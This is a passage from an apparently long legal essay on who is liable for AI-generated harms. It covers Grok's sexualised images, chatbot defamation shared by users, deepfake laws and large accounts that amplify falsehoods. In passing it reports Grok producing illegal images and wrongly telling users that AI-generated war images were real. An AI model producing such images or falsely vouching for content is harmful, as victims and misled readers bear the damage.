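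Grok is a general tool, so the rule on safety measures is the one that matters for it. Parliament's position in March would have exempted systems with "effective" measures that prevent users from making these images. The May agreement requires "reasonable" ones. A measure can be reasonable and still fail, so the later wording is more lenient toward a company whose good filter a determined user defeats. It also leaves a regulator to decide how good a filter has to be, which regulators haven't had time to do.

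Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule, since it was already slow to enforce the old ones against X. She is right that a second ban won't help if nobody enforces the first. But the new ban covers nudification apps with no social network attached, which the Digital Services Act doesn't because it regulates platforms.

### Aiding a crime in Germany

Criminal law requires more than either ban. In Germany, possessing a realistic image of child sexual abuse is a crime even when the image doesn't show a real event, so a user who orders one commits the main offence. Staff at the provider could be guilty of aiding it under section 27 of the Criminal Code. They would need intent regarding both their own help and the user's crime. Carelessness isn't enough, but a weak form of intent is, in which a person recognises that the crime may well happen and accepts this.

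Germany's rule on aiding a crime could make criminals of almost anyone who sells a useful product, so the Federal Court of Justice has limited it for everyday services such as banking or legal advice. Providers are guilty of aiding a crime if they know the customer is interested only in committing it. If they merely think a crime is possible, they normally aren't guilty, unless the risk was so high that they were in effect siding with a customer plainly inclined to offend.

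The operators of nudification apps that advertise with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want" could hardly claim to offer an everyday service. The staff of a general image tool with a serious filter probably could, even if a user got past the filter. Grok in early January 2026 is a harder case. A defence lawyer would say that only one image in 200 appeared to show a child, so nearly all its users wanted something else. A prosecutor would answer that this came to about 2,000 such images a day, that the reports were public, and that the tool stayed on. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger once someone with the power to switch off the feature had read those reports.

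German criminal law punishes people, not companies, although a company can receive an administrative fine. A prosecutor must therefore find an individual who both knew about the illegal images and could act, which is the problem of many hands again. If the engineers who saw the reports couldn't stop the tool, and the managers who could stop it never read the reports, there may be nobody to convict.

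### How much should a provider have to know?

The three rules differ most for a company that did its best.

| Rule | A user outwits a good filter | The company ignores reports of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's law | The company is liable | The company is liable |
| EU ban | Probably no breach | Probably a breach, for lack of reasonable measures |
| German law on aiding | Probably nobody is guilty | Staff who knew and could have acted may be guilty |

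The case for strict liability is that victims can rarely prove what went on inside a company and often can't find the user. The provider can find the user, decides how much to spend on safety, and earns money from the tool. A rule that holds companies liable only for what they knew also gives them a reason not to look. A company with only two or three people responsible for safety will learn very little that could later be used to prove it knew.

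The case against holding companies liable is that they will block lawful pictures too. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. Booksellers would have sold only the books they had inspected, and the public would have lost access to many lawful ones. Unlike a bookseller, an image provider can use software to inspect every picture before the user receives it, but no software can tell from a picture whether the subject consented.

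This makes Minnesota's refusal to recognise consent seem less odd. Even a careful company will make mistakes if it has to tell willing subjects from unwilling ones, but it can avoid that judgement by refusing to undress any recognisable person, which requires checking only what it can see. Adults lose little by this, since they can still take nude photos of themselves. The loss would be far greater if lawmakers applied strict liability to text, for the reasons defenders of chatbot immunity give.

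Strict liability therefore suits a narrow ban on tools built to undress people, because those tools have little lawful use to protect. For general image generators, the EU's test of reasonable measures seems fairer, provided that regulators judge a company by what it could have found out as well as what it knew. Under that test, it would matter that X's Safety account was warning users about illegal prompts about ten days before xAI restricted the tool for everyone.

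## Is a person who shares content liable as if they had written it?

Neither the stranger who posted the screenshot about the councillor nor the owner of the big account used an AI model, so rules about prompts and image tools don't apply to them. The law on repeating other people's accusations does, and it is probably stricter than most people assume when they share something. The United States has the strict rule too, but American courts interpret Section 230 as exempting almost everything that people repost online.

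### The republication rule

American judges often rely on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law. Under section 578 (reproduced in a Yale Law Tech handout, 2021), anyone who "repeats or otherwise republishes" a defamatory statement is liable as if they had published it first. The originator remains liable too, so if a news agency sends out a defamatory story, the victim can sue the agency and every newspaper that prints it.

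Judges often justify the rule with the proverb that tale bearers are as bad as tale makers. The rule also has a practical justification, because if naming a source were a defence, each person who repeated a rumour could point to the one before. The victim would have to trace the rumour to its first speaker, who might be unknown or dead. In the councillor's case the claim traces back to a chatbot, so this reason for the rule is at least as strong.

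Section 581 sets a more lenient rule for anyone who "only delivers or transmits" what somebody else published, such as a bookseller. They are liable only if they know, or have information from which a reasonable person would infer, that the material is defamatory. The California Supreme Court's *Barrett v. Rosenthal* calls this a practical distinction, because publishers usually know what they print and nobody expects a bookseller to have read every book in the shop. By that reasoning, a person who reposts a screenshot, like the owner of the big account, is closer to a newspaper, because they picked one short text and could read all of it. A recommender system is closer to the bookseller, at least until somebody complains.

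Republishers have the same constitutional defences as the original speaker. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?* explains that a public official suing someone who repeated a claim must prove actual malice, meaning at least serious doubts about the truth, while a private person normally has to prove only negligence. A few states require no fault when the matter is purely private, such as an accusation of adultery. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court declined to revisit the standard for public figures when it refused to hear Alan Dershowitz's appeal against CNN, according to a post in Techdirt's *actual malice* archive.

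The councillor held office, so under these rules she would probably lose against a stranger who sincerely believed the screenshot. If the post had also accused her husband, who held no office, he would only have to show that posting an unsourced accusation of crime was careless, which isn't difficult. Treating people who share content as if they had written it doesn't make everyone in the chain equally at fault. A rival on the council who knew there was no prosecution and reposted the screenshot anyway would meet the fault standard for claims by public officials, even if nobody at the model provider did.

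### What sharers say in their defence

Quoting a chatbot accurately doesn't protect someone who writes "the chatbot says prosecutors have charged her", because a court asks whether the repeated claim is true. Volokh gives the example of a Rhode Island newspaper that reported a rumour linking a local developer to a series of fires. The newspaper added that some residents "stretch available facts" and that fire officials blamed local children, but in 1985 the state's highest court held that the report could still be defamatory.

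The excuse "the AI said it" comes closest to working as a version of the wire service defence, which *The Law and Economics of Online Republication* (Perry, 2021) describes among several exceptions to republisher liability. A newspaper may reprint a story from a recognised, reliable source of daily news if nothing in it looks wrong, the paper doesn't know it is false, and it makes no substantial changes. The courts reasoned that small papers can't check everything the agencies send them. A chatbot whose own terms disclaim accuracy would have trouble counting as a reliable source of news. Somebody who reprinted the invented quotations from Ars Technica's story on Scott Shambaugh would have had a better case, because Ars Technica is an established news site.

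A person who posts the screenshot to show that the chatbot made up the accusation knows that it is false. That would normally count heavily against them, so their defence has to be that the post as a whole doesn't accuse her of anything. This defence should succeed if the correction is as prominent as the screenshot, but it is weaker if the correction is in a reply that few people open.

A hedge like "if true" doesn't protect the owner of the big account, as Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*. A newspaper can't accuse a man of child abuse and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. The Restatement holds people who repeat a story liable even if they say they don't believe it. A hedge can even hurt the person who wrote it, because the councillor has to prove serious doubts and "if true" is some evidence of doubt.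 It is weak evidence, though, since people also use the phrase when they are merely excited.

A person may privately pass on a rumour, labelled as a rumour, to someone with a real interest in hearing it, if their relationship and the stakes make that reasonable. In the Restatement's example, a parent who tells a daughter that people suspect her fiancé of embezzlement is protected from liability even if the parent doesn't believe it. A resident could probably send the screenshot on the same terms to a friend who was about to go into business with the councillor, but the owner of the account has no such relationship with two million followers.

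Not knowing that a text is synthetic is rarely a defence in itself, because a false accusation is just as false if a human invented it. But it can affect how far the person who shared it was at fault. The councillor post reads like a local news item, and believing it is more understandable in a reader who took it for one than in a reader who knew a chatbot had written it. Labels on synthetic content therefore make it harder for people who share it to argue that they weren't at fault. According to China Daily, China's rules require platforms to check uploads for hidden markers and to put a visible warning on anything they confirm or suspect to be AI-generated. A Chinese user who shares a post with that warning would find it hard to claim they trusted it as reporting.

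### Links, likes and reposts

The sharer's remaining excuse is that they only linked to a post or liked it, and so didn't publish anything. Perry found that courts outside the United States use three tests, and that courts using the same test don't always agree.

Under the first test, people who pass something on are liable if they endorsed it. Two German appeals courts, in Frankfurt and Dresden, held that sharing a Facebook post is not an endorsement in itself. But the Dresden court found that one user had endorsed a post by calling it too worthy of consideration to be withheld. "Big if true" similarly presents the bribery charge as worth attention, though the "if" gives the owner of the big account an argument that the German user didn't have. A criminal court in Zurich was much stricter in 2017, when it convicted a man for liking comments that accused an animal rights activist of racism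 and antisemitism.

Israel's Supreme Court asks instead whether the user knowingly brought the content to new people. In *Shaul v. Nidaily*, decided in January 2020, it held that sharing a post about a local newspaper was a new publication and that liking one was not. It reasoned that people who share a post intend others to see it, while an algorithm that users neither understand nor control determines whether a like shows the post to anyone else. When courts set damages, they should still take into account that someone else had already published the statement.

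Canadian courts ask whether the user repeated the content. The Supreme Court held in *Crookes v. Newton* (2011) that linking is not publishing, because a hyperlink only shows readers that something exists and where to find it. Two judges would have made an exception for users who endorse the content they link to. An Australian court later used their approach against a trade union that had introduced a newspaper article and invited readers to see the "full story". Perry thinks Facebook shares and reposts probably count as repetition in Canada, because they display the original.

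The stranger's screenshot easily meets the Israeli and Canadian tests, since it showed the whole accusation to new readers. The endorsement test is harder to apply because it normally depends on whether the sharer adopted another person's view, and the councillor post didn't express anyone's view. In Goffman's terms, the post has no principal until someone endorses it, and a sharer who does so becomes its first principal. That seems a good reason to be stricter with people who endorse synthetic accusations than with people who endorse accusations made by a person.

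### American immunity for users

In the United States, the republication rule still governs print and conversation. Online, Section 230 protects any "user" of an interactive computer service from being treated as the publisher of someone else's information, and in 2006 the California Supreme Court gave "user" its ordinary meaning. The defendant in that case, Ilena Rosenthal, ran an internet discussion group. She had posted to two newsgroups an article she received by email, which accused a doctor, Timothy Polevoy, of stalking a radio producer. According to the plaintiffs, she kept reposting messages about them after one plaintiff, Stephen Barrett, warned her that the messages were false.

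The lower court held that Rosenthal could be liable as a distributor, like a bookseller who has received a complaint about a book. The California Supreme Court disagreed. It also refused to treat active users, who choose what to repost, differently from passive ones, reasoning that choosing what to publish is what publishers do and that Congress had protected publishers. It admitted that immunity for people who deliberately spread defamation has "disturbing implications" but left any change to Congress.

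New Hampshire's highest court reached the same result in 2022, on facts close to the councillor's. A student had hacked a school website to suggest that a teacher wanted sex with students and their parents. Another student tweeted a picture of the page, and others retweeted it. The teacher couldn't work for about six months. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Retweeters Immune from Defamation Liability Under 47 U.S.C. § 230*, she argued that Congress meant "users" to refer to places such as libraries and internet cafés. The court found the word unambiguous and held that the retweeters were immune.

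The immunity does not cover what sharers add themselves. *Section 230 Protects Retweeting* (2022), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, contrasts the New Hampshire case with one in which a user lost protection by adding new material to a retweet. "Big if true" adds no accusation, and courts have protected even people who linked to a defamatory report and urged others to read it. The stranger and the owner of the big account are therefore probably both immune in the United States, though a court elsewhere in the country could refuse to follow California and New Hampshire.

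Supporters of this immunity say that ordinary users have no lawyers, no insurance and no time to check what they pass on, so fear of lawsuits would silence them. Perry answers that the republication rule always applied to ordinary people offline too. A dissenting judge in *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 case about an email newsletter on stolen art, wanted to protect only people who took no active part in selecting the material. Under his test, the owner of the big account could have been sued and the host would have been protected, which seems to fit their share of the fault better.

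The California court said victims could still sue the originator, but that protects them less when the originator is a model. The councillor can sue the provider, and Perry notes that in most countries an originator is also liable for republication it could have foreseen, which should include screenshots. But if the provider wins because nobody there was at fault, as OpenAI did against Walters, she can sue only the anonymous user.

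### When the words came from the sharer's own chatbot

Suppose the anonymous user had posted the answer without the stranger's help. Users, like companies, lose Section 230's protection for content they helped create, as a Congressional Research Service paper points out. The user typed the prompt, so the answer seems to have been partly the user's own.

An article in Reason starts from the opposite view, that the chatbot is the content provider and the speaker. Because the statute refers to a "person or entity", the provider would legally have to be the company behind the chatbot. On this view, a user who posts the chatbot's answer is reposting the company's words, much as Rosenthal reposted an article from her inbox.

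Which view fits depends on the prompt, as it did for the provider. A user who asked for the accusation can't call it someone else's, but one who only asked why the councillor had resigned has a good claim to immunity if they didn't make the accusation stronger before posting it. An American user could therefore post an unchecked script in a video, as the Beijing defendant did, and perhaps never be held liable. But a user who turned the answer into a headline such as "Corrupt councillor charged" would have written a defamatory statement of their own.

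*Batzel* suggests another obstacle. The majority held that a sender "provides" information only if the recipient could reasonably believe it was meant for publication, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the email met this test. A chatbot's answer goes to one person in what looks like a private conversation. But the large providers give users the rights to outputs and know that people publish them, so a user could reasonably think the company didn't object to publication.

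The user and the provider can't both be right if each says the other is the sole author. Volokh observes that traditional Section 230 cases at least assume that a victim can hold the actual creator of the speech liable (The Volokh Conspiracy). A court that protects the user because the company composed the accusation should find it very hard to protect the company too.

### England's version of the rule

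English courts apply the same rule, called the repetition rule, and its best-known online application involved a tweet. In November 2012 the BBC programme *Newsnight* broadcast an accusation that an unnamed senior Conservative from the Thatcher years had sexually abused boys in care. People online guessed that he was Lord McAlpine, who was innocent. Two days later Sally Bercow, the wife of the Speaker of the House of Commons, tweeted "Why is Lord McAlpine trending?", followed by the words "innocent face".

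In *McAlpine v Bercow* (2013), the High Court held that Sally Bercow's tweet, "Why is Lord McAlpine trending? \*Innocent face\*", accused him of abusing boys. The judge thought that readers would take "innocent face" as ironic. They already knew of the accusation, which had been reported without his name, and Bercow supplied the name. Under the repetition rule, she was therefore treated as having made the whole allegation against him. She settled the case. Adding "big if true" to a shared accusation would probably not protect the sharer in an English court, because the post still repeats the full accusation.

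In England the councillor wouldn't have to prove that any sharer was at fault, and the sharers would have to prove that the charge was true. Showing that a chatbot had produced the charge would not be enough. The councillor would still have to show actual or likely serious harm to her reputation, under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013. The UK Supreme Court held in 2019 that this depends on a statement's actual effect as well as its words, so she might fail against a stranger with hardly any followers.

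Under section 8, the one-year limit for suing runs from the first time a person publishes a statement to the public, unless they later publish it in a materially different way. Under the old law, every delivery of a text was a new publication, and in 1849 the Duke of Brunswick won a case over a newspaper article from 1830 because his agent had just bought a back copy. The new rule protects only someone who repeats their own publication, so a new one-year limit starts for each person who shares the councillor post.

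Section 5 gives a website's operator a defence if it wasn't the one who posted the statement. The defence fails if the victim couldn't identify the poster and sent a proper complaint, but the operator didn't follow a set procedure, which can end in the statement's removal. X might struggle to use this defence for a reply that Grok posts from its own account, although X could argue that xAI is a separate company. The lawyer Paul Tweed was reportedly preparing a group action against several technology companies in 2025. He plans to argue that the defence doesn't cover AI output because it is new material, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025). As of November 2025, no British court had decided a libel claim over AI-generated content.

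Under section 10, a court can hear a claim against someone who was not the author, editor or publisher only if it isn't reasonably practicable to sue any of those three. So a victim who can't find the author, and has no editor or publisher to sue, can sue someone further from the source. The Act takes its definitions from the Defamation Act 1996. An author is the originator of a statement, unless they never intended it to be published. An editor is anyone with editorial responsibility for the content or for "the decision to publish it".

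These definitions don't fit synthetic content well. The anonymous user may not be an author, since they composed no accusation and perhaps never meant to publish one. If the provider counts as the author, a claimant can easily find and sue it, which might block claims against people further along the chain. The stranger and the owner of the big account probably couldn't use that protection, because each decided to publish the screenshot and so looks like an editor. Section 10 would be more useful to someone who only carried the post, such as a data storage company.

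### Comments under someone else's post in Australia

Australia's High Court has held that people can be publishers of words they neither repeated nor read. The case concerned Dylan Voller, who became known across the country after a 2016 television programme showed how guards treated him in youth detention. Several media companies posted stories about him on their Facebook pages, and he sued them over comments there in which members of the public accused him of serious crimes.

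In *Fairfax Media Publications v Voller* (2021), five of the seven judges of the High Court of Australia held that media companies were publishers of readers' comments on their Facebook pages. They reasoned that anyone who voluntarily takes part in communicating something publishes it, even without knowing what it says or intending to communicate it. The companies had encouraged the comments by setting up the pages and posting stories there. The two dissenting judges would have required a closer link between a story and the comment under it. The court decided only whether the companies were publishers, so they could still raise defences.

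Voller matters for synthetic content because comment threads now include text written by chatbots. If someone running a local page in Australia asked why a councillor had resigned, and a follower pasted in a chatbot's answer, the person running the page could be the publisher of that answer. That would be harsh on a volunteer who hadn't seen the comment. New South Wales and some other parts of Australia have softened the rule since 2024. People who administer an online page there now have a defence if they offer an accessible way to complain and take reasonable steps within seven days of a complaint.

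### Laws against sharing fakes

Defamation law poorly suits fake nude images, because a caption admitting that the picture is fake may remove the false statement without removing the humiliation. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such an image online without the person's consent. For images of adults, the prosecution must also show that the publication caused harm or was meant to, and that the picture was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the person shown is a minor. England has its own offence of sharing intimate images.

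A person can commit the offence by reposting an image that someone else made and posted first. Not knowing that the image is synthetic is little help as a defence, because the Act separately punishes people who publish real intimate images without consent. Section 230 doesn't protect a person who reposts the image, because it doesn't affect federal criminal law.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The provision on copies is especially useful to victims, who would otherwise have to pursue each person who shared the image. The deadline gives platforms a reason to remove content before checking it, a risk that is acceptable for nude images but would be more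 serious for accusations against politicians.

As enacted in 2023, Minnesota's law on election deepfakes makes it a crime to spread a realistic fake of a person without their consent in the 90 days before an election, if the sharer intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. The sharer must also be someone who "knows or reasonably should know" that the item is fake. Because the law requires intent but not actual knowledge, a campaigner who wants a damaging video to be real, and so doesn't check it, could be guilty.

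*Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to this law, shows how a repost can carry more legal risk than the original. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published an AI-generated video, labelled as a parody, in which Vice President Kamala Harris appeared to say things she never said. Elon Musk shared it without a label, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, shared Musk's post without adding one. On 9 February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls had no standing to challenge the law because his labelled video wasn't a deepfake as the law defines it. The court held that Franson did have standing because a reasonable viewer could have taken her post as real.

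She still lost her request to suspend the law during the case, because she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for (The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*). The judges didn't decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

X challenged the law separately, arguing that Section 230 overrides it. In 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed that claim because X had offered no evidence that it ever spreads deepfakes to influence an election. She described the company as "agnostic" about its users' motives, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. She left X's First Amendment claim for later.

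Franson would have a better Section 230 argument than X. She is plainly a user, the video was somebody else's, and the statute overrides inconsistent state laws and has no general exception for state crimes. Minnesota could reply that the label was part of what Kohls published, so the video without it is not quite the same information.

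## Does a large audience bring more responsibility?

Mary Franson shared the Harris video from a post by Elon Musk, who has the largest following on X. Neither Minnesota's law on election deepfakes nor the republication rule treats them differently. Yet many people would expect more care from Musk. They would probably also blame the account with two million followers more than the stranger who posted the screenshot about the councillor, though both spread the same accusation without checking it.

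### How few people do most of the spreading

The best-known evidence comes from *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024), which followed 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter (now X) from August to November 2020, around the presidential election. Just 2,107 of them, about 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites shared by the whole group. These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women. Three-quarters of their posts were retweets, and the study found little sign that the posting was automated. According to heise online's *X/Twitter*, a limit of 50 retweets a day would have affected 90% of the supersharers but only 1% of all users.

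Supersharers stood out for how much they posted, which is different from having a large audience. About 5% of the registered voters on Twitter followed at least one. The study counted what followers could have seen in their feeds, not what they read or believed. It classified whole websites as fake news sources without checking each story, and it couldn't show whether the supersharers meant to mislead anyone.

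AI-generated content shows a similar, weaker concentration. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran detection software on 24.7 million posts about the 2024 US election. About 10% of image sharers accounted for 80% of the AI-generated images, and 3% of text sharers accounted for 80% of the AI-generated text. The text figure is uncertain because the software flagged only 1.4% of posts. If it wrongly flagged even one in a hundred human-written posts, most of the posts it flagged were written by people. The study also counted AI-generated content whether or not it was false.

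Two other studies looked at misleading posts on X using Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to posts and other users rate them. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025, of which 6,024 contained AI-generated content. Those posts received about 16% more reposts than the others, after adjustment for topic, follower count and several other factors. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) used more than 150,000 flagged posts with images or videos, up to January 2026. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of image posts as among all image posts. For videos the figure was 1.25.

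Drolsbach and colleagues concluded that smaller accounts are disproportionately responsible for spreading AI-generated misinformation. But the accounts behind the AI-generated posts had 596,000 followers on average, compared with 882,000 for the rest. A few very large accounts probably raise both averages, but these users are hardly obscure. Both studies also leave out falsehoods that nobody wrote a note about, and many of those probably had few readers.

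Accounts with small followings can reach large audiences. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, describes two networks of about 20 X accounts each in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). Their posts, which included AI-generated battle scenes, drew more than a billion views in the first month of the Iran war. The accounts in the larger network had just under a million followers between them but got 772 million of those views. ISD attributes this to X's recommender system and to accounts with more than 50,000 followers, which reposted, quoted or replied to the larger network's posts over 2,000 times. The total includes views of accurate posts, and ISD thinks the networks probably inflated their popularity artificially.

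None of this research shows how much any amplifier added. AI-generated falsehoods might spread further because of how they look, or because their creators choose more striking subjects, and Drolsbach and colleagues say their data can't establish cause. When a big account reposts something that is already spreading, the view count doesn't separate people who saw it because of the repost from those who would have seen it anyway. A platform could measure the effect of reposts by hiding a random selection of them and comparing the results, but outside researchers can't.

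### The duty to check

The simplest argument for expecting more from large accounts is about expected harm. Suppose that a claim has a probability *p* of being false, that *n* people will see it, and that each view of a false claim does harm *h* on average. Then

expected harm = *p* × *n* × *h*.

If the stranger has 200 followers and the big account has two million, the big account's expected harm is 10,000 times greater, but searching for any report of a prosecution takes each of them the same few minutes. American negligence law has a similar test, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under it, a person is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By that reasoning, a big account can be careless for skipping a check that a small one could reasonably skip.

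The formula is wrong to treat every viewer alike. A false bribery charge may hurt the councillor more when a thousand of her neighbours read it than when a million strangers do. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) studied 112 false or misleading items that the charity Full Fact had fact-checked and linked, sometimes tentatively, to AI. Of these, 22 had at least a million views. The researchers judged that more than half of the 22 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, for example because the subject was trivial. A fake video of a Conservative MP announcing his defection to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, but the claim came up at Prime Minister's Questions. The sample reflects what Full Fact chose to check, and the harm ratings depend on the researchers' own model, but the findings are a good reason not to treat follower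 counts as a measure of damage. A local news page with 800 followers may owe the councillor more care than a celebrity abroad.

People also can't always predict their audience. The owner of the big account knew roughly how many people would see the repost, but a person with 200 followers usually can't know that a recommender system will show their post to a million people. It seems fair to judge what people do before posting by the audience they could expect, and what they do afterwards by the audience they got. Someone whose post unexpectedly takes off wasn't necessarily careless to post it, but they can still delete or correct it, often sooner than anyone else can. In the data from Chrysidis and colleagues, AI-generated videos typically went more than 11 hours without a Community Note, and notes appear under a post only after other users have rated them.

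Asking a chatbot is not enough to check whether content is real. According to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, Grok wrongly told users that many AI-generated images from the war were real.

### What a repost adds

Big accounts also lend their credibility to what they share. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that a retired general who once commanded US Special Operations Command posted an AI-altered image of security forces shooting a protester in Minneapolis. The image got more than nine million views. Many viewers would assume that a man with his career could recognise a doctored picture of a shooting. Musk shared an AI-generated image of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which drew 1.7 million views although no such attack had taken place.

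Philosophers disagree about whether reposting a claim amounts to making it. Neri Marsili argued in 2021 that retweeting is an unusual kind of quotation that points to another person's words instead of reproducing them, and that it is not endorsement. Regina Rini had placed more responsibility on sharers in 2017. She called sharing on social media a "bent" form of testimony, because people treat a friend's post as a reason to believe a story while the friend denies having vouched for it. She suggested that platforms give users a reputation score based on how often they share stories that fact-checkers dispute.

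Marsili's view fits how people use the repost button, since they repost things that amuse or anger them as well as things they believe. But the dispute matters less than it seems, because people can be to blame without asserting anything. A guide who silently points walkers across a frozen lake hasn't asserted that the ice will hold, but would still be to blame if the guide hadn't checked and the ice broke. The walkers rely on the guide's judgement about where to go, and followers rely in a similar way on a big account's judgement about what to look at, though most of them know the account is less careful than a guide.

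Reposts are often criticism, which limits what the ISD figures can show, because ISD's count of big accounts includes any that quoted or answered the posts to attack them. A critic who has worked out that a picture is fake has already done the checking, but still has to make the correction hard to miss, since followers may see the picture and scroll past the comment.

Another reply is that one repost changes little, because the falsehood would have spread without it. That is often a fair excuse for the stranger with 200 followers. It is weaker for the owner of the big account, because some of the people who would supposedly have spread the post anyway saw it there first. Even if the post was already widespread, the repost could persuade people who had doubted it, because an account they trust treated it as news.

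The objection about free speech is harder to answer. Journalists and opposition politicians with large followings may stop discussing serious accusations if every mistake brings a heavier penalty. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories on X, distinguishes automated accounts from people, who have a right to free expression that any restriction must take into account. Governments can also misuse a follower threshold. In Egypt, for example, a 2018 law brings personal accounts with 5,000 or more followers under rules written for the press, and lets the state's media regulator block those that publish false news.

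This is a strong argument against giving governments special powers over popular accounts, but a much weaker one against the moral claim that someone with two million followers should look for a source before repeating an accusation of crime. That duty covers factual claims about identifiable people, not opinions.

### Getting paid for attention

Unlike a bystander, someone who earns money each time people look at a post has a stake in what happens, and earns that money whether or not the post is true. X shares revenue with paying subscribers according to the engagement their posts attract, which researchers quoted by Arab News say rewards false and sensational material. One such account posted an AI-generated video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, which more than two million people saw, and ignored an X executive's request to label it.

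TikTok has a similar scheme. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand low-quality AI content, notes that creators need at least 100,000 views in 30 days to qualify, so the scheme favours whatever goes viral. Some businesses also pay people to present content. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) describes "ghost creators", who are paid to present AI-written scripts and reach millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. In Goffman's terms they are animators, but viewers see their faces and so have a person to believe.

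Payment makes it hard to claim innocence, but it doesn't prove a motive. Someone can earn a few dollars from a post they sincerely believed, and ISD couldn't tell whether money or ideology drove the networks it studied. Still, it is more reasonable to expect people to check what they post if they make a living from other people's attention, because they can spend some of their working time on accuracy.

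Some accounts also buy their audience. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the code that X released in 2023 multiplied a paying subscriber's ranking score by four for followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer operate in the 2025 release, where paid status is one input to a ranking model whose weights X hasn't published. Subscribers can't easily call reach they paid for an accident, though X sold it to them and wrote the formula.

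Platforms can also avoid the free speech objection by ending payment for a post without removing it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that Medium, Pixiv and Reddit ban users from earning money from AI-generated content. ISD reports that X adopted a policy in 2026 against unlabelled AI-generated war footage, with loss of income as one penalty, but enforced it inconsistently. Such rules can't stop people who want influence instead of income, and a total ban on earning money from AI-generated content also penalises honest creators.

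### Where the law counts followers

Few laws set separate duties for large accounts. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) classifies 409 laws, drafts and policies on false or harmful online information, up to the end of 2025. Of these, 277 target creators, 219 target platforms and 208 target media organisations, while 185 cover people who knowingly share falsehoods and 69 cover people who share them unintentionally or carelessly. It has no category for accounts with large audiences, so the figures can't show how many laws resemble Egypt's. Since 2024, Spain has had a milder version that applies some broadcasting rules, mainly on advertising and protecting children, to influencers who earn at least €300,000 a year and have a million followers on one service.

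Audience size matters more once a victim has established liability. English courts award higher damages in defamation when more people have read the statement. In 2013 Lord McAlpine dropped his claims against Twitter users with fewer than 500 followers and asked them to give money to charity, but he continued to sue Sally Bercow, who had about 56,000. The law did not set this threshold, but it was sensible because the claims against small accounts were worth little. England's serious harm test can now exclude similar claims.

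A famous person may also have to pay for harm done when others repeat their words. In *McManus v Beckham* (2002), the owners of a memorabilia shop said that the singer Victoria Beckham had told customers that an autograph of her husband's on sale there was a fake. Newspapers reported the story. The Court of Appeal in London allowed the owners to seek damages for the harm done by the press coverage, because Beckham might have foreseen it. The same remark from an unknown customer would probably not have spread beyond the shop. By the same logic, the owner of the big account, who can expect thousands of reposts, could owe the councillor damages for some of the harm those reposts do.

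In 2013, China's highest court and its prosecutors set the threshold for criminal online defamation at 5,000 views or 500 reposts. That rule punishes people for how many strangers viewed or reposted their claim, whether or not they could have predicted it. This seems much less fair than the approach in Beckham's case.

Consumer law focuses on payment instead. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidance, people who endorse a product for money must disclose the payment, and can be liable for claims they know or should know are deceptive. An influencer with 3,000 followers has the same duty as one with three million. But the guidance covers advertising, so it wouldn't help the councillor unless somebody was using the accusation to sell something.

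### Paid boosts and bot networks in Brazil

In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 of the country's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, was partly unconstitutional. Under Article 19, a platform was normally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. The ruling put more responsibility on platforms, not account holders.

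Brazilian courts must now presume that a platform is liable for unlawful content, even if nobody has complained, when somebody paid to advertise or boost the content or when an artificial network, such as a group of bots, spread it. The platform can rebut the presumption by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to take the content down. The court that set this rule said expressly that it is not strict liability.

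The rule on paid boosts is easy to defend, because a platform that accepts money to show a post to more people can look at it first. Under the rule on bots, a platform can hardly say it is protecting a speaker's rights, because there is no genuine speaker. The bot rule will be harder to apply to networks like those ISD found, where people may have run the accounts by hand and reposted one another's posts.

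The councillor might gain little from either rule. The court kept the court-order requirement for crimes against honour, which in Brazil include defamation, and it is unclear how that exception applies to a defamatory post that somebody has paid to boost. Nobody paid to boost the big account's repost, so its two million followers would not trigger the presumption in Brazil either.

### When the recommender system is the amplifier

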